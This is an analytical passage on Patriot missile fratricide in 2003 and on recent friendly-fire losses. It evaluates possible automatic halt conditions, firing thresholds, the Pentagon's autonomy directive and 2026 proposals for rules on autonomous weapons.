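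A US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". The pilot survived in good condition, and a full investigation is under way.

Little else is known. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, wrote that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Central Command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats against ships and American forces, but it has not disclosed the weapon, the type of the other aircraft, the state of either aircraft's IFF or any warning. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, reported that Iran's armed forces blamed another F-16, while an Iranian news agency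 gave a conflicting account.

According to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026), the Pentagon's chief spokesman used the occasion to announce that the department would now say "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term is less accurate for some accidents. For example, by Hawley's account, the crews who shot down White's jet had targeted a false track, not the jet.

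### Which gaps came back

Only the Gettysburg case is documented well enough for a close comparison with 2003.

| Gap in 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 | F-15Es, March 2026 | F-16, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System or crew mistook a jet for a missile | Recurred | Unlikely, if a fighter pilot fired at close range | Unknown |
| IFF did not identify a friendly aircraft | Recurred | Unknown | Unknown |
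| Poor coordination over returning aircraft | Recurred | Unknown | Unknown |
| Crew lacked a link to the wider picture | No sign of the same isolation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Warning came too late or had no effect | Recurred | No warning reported | No warning reported |
| False track with no real object | Did not recur | Did not recur, if the video is genuine | Unknown |

All three losses, like that of the Tornado, happened while enemy missiles or drones were a real threat. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. Such pressure probably makes crews quicker to fire, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because many crews under the same pressure identify aircraft correctly.

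The return of the IFF gap is the most discouraging result because the military had known about it for so long. The RAF's remedy was to warn aircrews when their transponders failed. On Gettysburg, at least part of the problem seems to have been on the ship, and a cockpit warning would not have helped with that part. The sailors deciding whether to fire needed to know that their own means of recognising friendly aircraft were unreliable.

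## Halt conditions that might have stopped each engagement

One halt condition for the battery that shot down the Tornado could have been an order to hold fire on any anti-radiation missile symbol until someone outside the battery had checked the track. The order would have applied for as long as the battery lacked a data link and Mode 1 codes.

The table shows how eight possible rules compare with the record. "Yes" under an aircraft means only that the rule would have called for a halt; the aircraft's survival would still have depended on what people did next.

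| Halt if... | Did the battery have the data? | Tornado | F/A-18 | Any of the nine real missile engagements? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification rests on one source and the battalion link is down | Yes | Yes | No, the link was working | Possibly one, if the rule covered ballistic missiles | None to check; unknown for an outside answer |
| The label names a weapon not known in the theatre | No, it would have come from intelligence staff | Probably not | No | No | None, if staff prepared a list |
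| The track lies on a published friendly return route | Unknown | Yes, if the battery had the route | Probably not, as the jets had no protected corridor | Unknown | Seconds, if the screen shows the route |
| A ballistic missile track has no plausible launch point | Yes | Does not apply | No | Unknown, probably not | Seconds |
| No sensor except a Patriot radar has detected the ballistic missile | Only over a link | Does not apply | Almost certainly | Unknown | Unknown |
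| False tracks have recently appeared nearby | Yes, from the crews' own experience | Unknown | Yes | Probably several | None to check; unknown for confirmation |
| The track has been in the air for longer than the missile could fly | Yes, if the track was unbroken | Unknown | Probably, unless the missile was a new track | Almost certainly not | None, if the computer keeps count |
| After launch, the target leaves its predicted path | Yes | Unknown | Possibly | Unknown | None before launch; seconds to act |

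All nine Iraqi missiles were ballistic, so a rule that applied only to anti-radiation missile symbols would not have halted any engagement against them. This is weak evidence that the rule is safe, because Iraq reportedly fired no anti-radiation missiles at ground systems. If an enemy did fire them, the rule might get a crew killed.

### Rules that fit the Tornado

The one-source rule is the best of the eight for the Tornado because a crew can check how many sources of identification it has, and whether the link works, hours before any symbol appears and without judging any track. The rule should cover only anti-radiation missiles, because a broader one might have delayed the battery's engagement of a real ballistic missile the day before.

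A list of weapons known to be in the theatre would probably have failed to fix the worldwide criteria the RAF Board complained about, because Iraq owned, or had once owned, anti-radiation missiles, and a careful intelligence officer would have listed them. A better rule would have been to hold fire unless someone had seen an Iraqi aircraft take off, since an aircraft has to carry such a missile. The Iraqi Air Force never flew, so that rule would have applied every night of the war. The battery could not have known on its own that no Iraqi aircraft were up, but the crew could have learned it from one short voice message over the relay.

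The return-route rule works only if the battery has the route data. McCarthy recommended safe-passage corridors and "weapon control volumes", presumably blocks of airspace with their own limits on firing, and wanted every system in the theatre to be able to display them. A real missile aimed at an air base might also cross a landing route, so a symbol on that route should lead to a check rather than an outright ban on firing.

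### Rules that fit the F/A-18

The launch-point rule would not have helped White, because the false track reportedly came with a launch point in Iraq. A computer that treats a track as ballistic can extend it backwards to a point on the ground even if nothing was launched there.

Requiring confirmation from another kind of sensor is a much better test. If no missile existed, a ship's radar or a satellite that detects the heat of a launch could have confirmed one only through a separate error. If Patriot had mislabelled White's jet, another sensor would have detected a jet. The rule would therefore have required a halt under either account of that night, provided that a second Patriot battery did not count as confirmation.

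The test's effect on engagements with real missiles is harder to judge. The Defense Science Board reported that enough other sensors had observed eight of the nine engagements to declare them successes. The Board did not say whether those sensors had detected the missiles before Patriot fired or whether their data could have reached a battery in time. The ninth engagement, which the Board judged only a probable success, is the most likely to have failed the test.

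A rule based on recent false tracks would have applied near Karbala, but it might have applied almost everywhere else too. Suppose that false missiles appear at random, on average λ times a day. The chance that at least one has appeared in the last *T* days is:

1 − e^(−λ*T*)

At a hypothetical rate of four anomalies a day, a rule that looked back 24 hours would be in force 98 per cent of the time. Looking back one hour would reduce that to about 15 per cent but miss a fault that returned every few hours. The reports from Kuwait were a good reason to require confirmation of every missile symbol, but not to stop firing at them altogether.

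The last chance to stop the engagement comes after launch. A turn would show that the target is not a ballistic missile that has burned its fuel, because such a missile cannot turn. A jet turning with acceleration *a* moves about ½*at*² away from its old path after *t* seconds. At 5 *g*, that is roughly 100 metres after two seconds and 390 metres after four. White died six seconds after his radio call, so a person would have had perhaps two seconds to notice the turn and order the interceptors to destroy themselves.

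Only a computer could act reliably in that time, but automatic self-destruction would be dangerous too, because real missiles do not always stay on their predicted paths. The Scuds of 1991 broke up in flight, unlike the Iraqi missiles of 2003, so a rule that worked in 2003 might have destroyed good interceptors in 1991.

### A track too old to be a missile

Alpha Battery's officers doubted that a jet already in flight could turn into a ballistic missile, and their reasoning can be made into a halt condition based on the age of a track. A ballistic missile with a range of 150 kilometres lands within about three minutes, so a track that is four minutes old cannot be one. Missiles with longer ranges would need a higher limit.

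A flight-time limit is possible for anti-radiation missiles as well. The slower Iraqi types had a range of 75 miles and a speed of 640 mph, so they could stay in the air for about seven minutes. McCarthy says the battery detected the Tornado when it re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, before it began to descend, but doesn't give the time. If the battery tracked the Tornado for more than seven minutes, the computer had enough information to rule out an anti-radiation missile.

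This rule poses little risk to real engagements, because no missile can trigger it. Its weakness is that radars lose tracks and start new ones, which resets the clock. It also would not have protected White if the false missile was a new track rather than a relabelled jet. It is still the most promising of the eight rules, because it uses data the battery already had and might have worked in both cases.

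### Lifting a halt

A halt is useful only if someone can get more information before time runs out. Asking the same crew to look at the same screen again would add as little information as the IFF check did for the Tornado.

Before firing on the Tornado, the Patriot crew would have done best to ask someone who knew where friendly aircraft were whether one was descending there. The Ministry of Defence mentions a US Air Force control and reporting centre in the area, with liaison staff. For the F/A-18, the battalion's command post was the wrong place to ask, because its staff already believed there was a missile. The E-3 crew could have provided new information, because they were tracking both jets as friendly.

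Whoever lifts a halt should have to name the new information that justifies it. This would take less time overall than the system the Air Force imposed after White's death, which required outside approval for every shot, because crews would need approval only for tracks that had set off a warning.

The order to resume should also name the target and be unambiguous, unlike "Bring your launchers to ready". A halt should take a battery out of automatic mode, so that making a launcher ready does not fire a missile.

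A sign that the system itself is wrong should suspend automatic fire at every target. Echo Battery's screens showed fifteen suspect missile symbols the day after White's death, and blocking fire at one would have left the other fourteen unblocked. Scharre describes a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it, which depends on the task and on the time between failure and correction. In the worst case he considers, an autonomous weapon keeps hitting the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

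### When nobody answers in time

Every halt needs a default for the case in which no answer comes. The right default depends on what the battery is protecting.

The threshold for firing that separated Safeguard from Patriot, *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), shows how much this matters. In the Tornado shootdown, the harm of hitting a friendly aircraft, *F*, was two deaths. If an anti-radiation missile would kill one person on average (*M* = 1), the crew should fire only if they are more than 67 per cent sure. If a chemical warhead would kill 200 soldiers (*M* = 200), they should fire if they are more than about 1 per cent sure. The missile death tolls are invented, but the two threats do call for very different thresholds.

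A battery defending only its own radar should hold fire by default. The missile that an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar destroyed the dish and hurt nobody, although the crew had reportedly taken cover. A crew can also stop transmitting, which removes the signal that the missile follows. Either choice can leave the battery without a working radar and unable to protect the troops behind it, so *M* should include that loss too. Commanders who choose this default are asking soldiers to accept some danger for the sake of aircrews, and should tell the soldiers so beforehand.

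When troops may be facing a chemical warhead, the default should usually be to fire. By a rough estimate, one in 13 symbols in Kuwait was a real missile. That is about 8 per cent, well above the 1 per cent threshold, so a crew that knew most of its symbols were false would still have had good reason to fire.

A report from another sensor could change that. If the sensor detects 95 per cent of real missiles and has not detected this one, the odds of a real missile fall from 1 to 12 to about 1 to 240, or 0.4 per cent, and the crew should hold fire. But the sensor's operators have to report that they looked and found nothing. If they do not reply, the odds stay at 1 to 12. Taking their silence to mean there is no missile would repeat, in reverse, the mistake of treating a missing IFF reply as proof of an enemy.

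The threshold also rests on the assumption that every false track endangers a friendly aircraft. Most did not, because usually nothing was there and a launch would only have wasted interceptors. Asking whether a friendly aircraft is near the interceptors' path may be more useful than asking whether the missile is real, and air controllers can probably answer the first question faster.

Fear of chemical weapons gave crews the strongest reason to fire by default, and it also left them less time to check the target. The Defense Science Board noted that this fear led the coalition to seek interceptions at high altitude. For a missile with a range of 150 kilometres, an interception at 15 kilometres comes about 14 seconds earlier than one at 5 kilometres. (The heights are illustrative, and the calculation again ignores air resistance.)

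### What McCarthy recommended

McCarthy's advice on isolated batteries was the closest he came to proposing a halt condition. He wanted the Army to reconsider whether such batteries should operate at all where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats, and to set specific criteria for operating them, such as having every IFF mode working.

Applied strictly, that would have shut down the battery in Kuwait and left nearby troops with less protection against ballistic missiles. A better condition would let a battery without codes or a link keep defending troops but bar it from firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles on its own judgement. McCarthy did not draw this distinction, perhaps because he studied only the Tornado.

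Most of his other recommendations would make false labels rarer or easier to catch:

- Planners should set return speeds and heights with nearby missile batteries in mind.
- Batteries should receive missile criteria suited to the theatre, by voice if the data link is down.
- Someone other than the people who loaded an aircraft's IFF codes should check them, using a separate copy of the codes.
- Controllers should interrogate each aircraft whenever they hand it over, and tell its crew if it does not reply.
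- Patriot crews should learn to classify targets for themselves and to override the computer.

The advice about IFF codes addresses a fault that an ordinary test would miss. If a ground crew loads the wrong codes and then tests the transponder against the same list, the transponder will pass. The advice about overriding the computer is less convincing, because the Tornado's flight path met the missile criteria. A crew trained to judge flight paths might well have agreed with the computer's classification of it as a missile.

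McCarthy also listed a system-wide requirement that operators be able to end an engagement after launch. Patriot crews already had a button for that in 2003, but no rule telling them when to press it.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), contains a general halt condition. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The clause covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it would seem to apply to Patriot in either mode.

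The Pentagon first adopted the policy in 2012, nine years after the shootdowns. Scharre (2023) pointed out that the 2023 revision added the limit on area and allowed for other limits, but also weakened the standard of proof. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

The clause alone would probably not have stopped either engagement. The crew that shot down the Tornado intended to destroy the object on their screen, and Patriot did so at the expected time and place. Near Karbala, the tactical director may have intended only to prepare the launchers, but the system could not detect that intent. The clause's phrase about other limits could include requirements for a working data link or confirmation by a second sensor, but a weapon can stop at such limits only if a commander or designer has written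 them in.

The clause also doesn't settle what should happen when a target changes after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. A Patriot interceptor that detects an aircraft instead of the expected missile raises much the same question.

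Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping key terms ambiguous and for still allowing some senior reviews to be waived. The directive can remain in force for up to ten years, but the White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. Just Security reported that the review was still under way on 24 July 2026. The deadline must have passed by late October, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text.

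### Proposals from 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with detailed rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require human supervision, ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the weapons selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testers would check that the weapons worked in realistic conditions. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

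Patriot already met several of these requirements in 2003, since its crews could supervise it, override it and order interceptors to self-destruct. The repository would have been more useful, because soldiers in Jordan and Kuwait saw the same false missiles and a shared record might have connected their reports before the invasion. The role for the testers would also have filled a gap, but the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testers' office by two-thirds.

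Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, former Pentagon officials, described the draft bill's rules as "micro-level regulation" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published on 14 October. They have a point, because a halt condition that suits a battery in Kuwait may be wrong for a ship, and Congress is poorly placed to write either. But Congress could require the services to write their own. The bill was still open to change on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

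Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, proposed that the Pentagon certify military AI systems before awarding contracts. Each system would come with a "model card" listing the conditions in which testers have validated it, the conditions in which it is likely to perform worse, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified. The group is mainly concerned with systems that learn from data, whose mistakes are harder to trace than those of Patriot's fixed rules.

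A card like this would have given Patriot's crews the written limits they seem to have lacked. But the Army bought Patriot long before 2003, and the missing codes, the missing link and the crowded radars were problems in the field. A certificate issued before the contract cannot show whether a battery still meets its conditions on a given night. Someone would have to check the battery against the card when it deploys and whenever something changes, and attach a halt condition to each mismatch.

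The group also wants a person to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires. It cites research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, to support its claim that people need about three seconds to gain even a basic grasp of a situation, and that their grasp keeps improving until about seven seconds.

A five-second delay before launch would not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers had longer than that by every published estimate. The delay might have saved White, the F/A-18 pilot. If the tactical director did not expect a launch, a countdown on the screen would have clearly warned of one, and pressing "engage hold" takes little time. But Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate a delay, and Patriot would be an obvious candidate for the exemption.

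### Are these rules only hindsight?

Testing the eight rules against the same two shootdowns that inspired them makes them look better than they are, because anyone who knows how an accident happened can write a rule that would have prevented it. The Patriot crews also saw many details that turned out not to matter, and nobody now proposes rules about those. Hawley accused the Army's board of hindsight bias, and the same charge could apply to anyone who now draws up a list of halt conditions.

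Adding rules also has a cost that two accidents cannot reveal. Suppose all eight rules applied to every missile, and each wrongly stopped one real engagement in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would stop a given engagement is:

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

About five of the nine real engagements would then have triggered a halt. If an army adopted the new rule that each accident suggests, its batteries would soon hardly be able to fire.

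However, much of the evidence behind these rules predates the shootdowns. People in the military already knew about Mode 4's failures in exercises, Patriot's targeting of friendly forces in tests in 2000 and 2002, the false missiles in Kuwait and the isolated battery's missing equipment. Even before the Tornado was shot down, this was enough to show that an isolated battery with one unreliable way of recognising friends should be slower to fire.

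This reply supports the rules about a single source of identification, recent false tracks and confirmation by another sensor. It gives little support to the rule about a target that leaves its predicted path, because that rule comes mostly from knowing that White tried to evade. Even a well-documented fault does not show how many real missiles a rule would let through. The Army could have estimated that number before the war by testing draft rules on recorded exercises and simulated raids, including some that had not been used to devise the rules.

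The rule about old tracks is the easiest to defend against the charge of hindsight, because Alpha's officers in effect applied it that night, before they knew the missile was not real.
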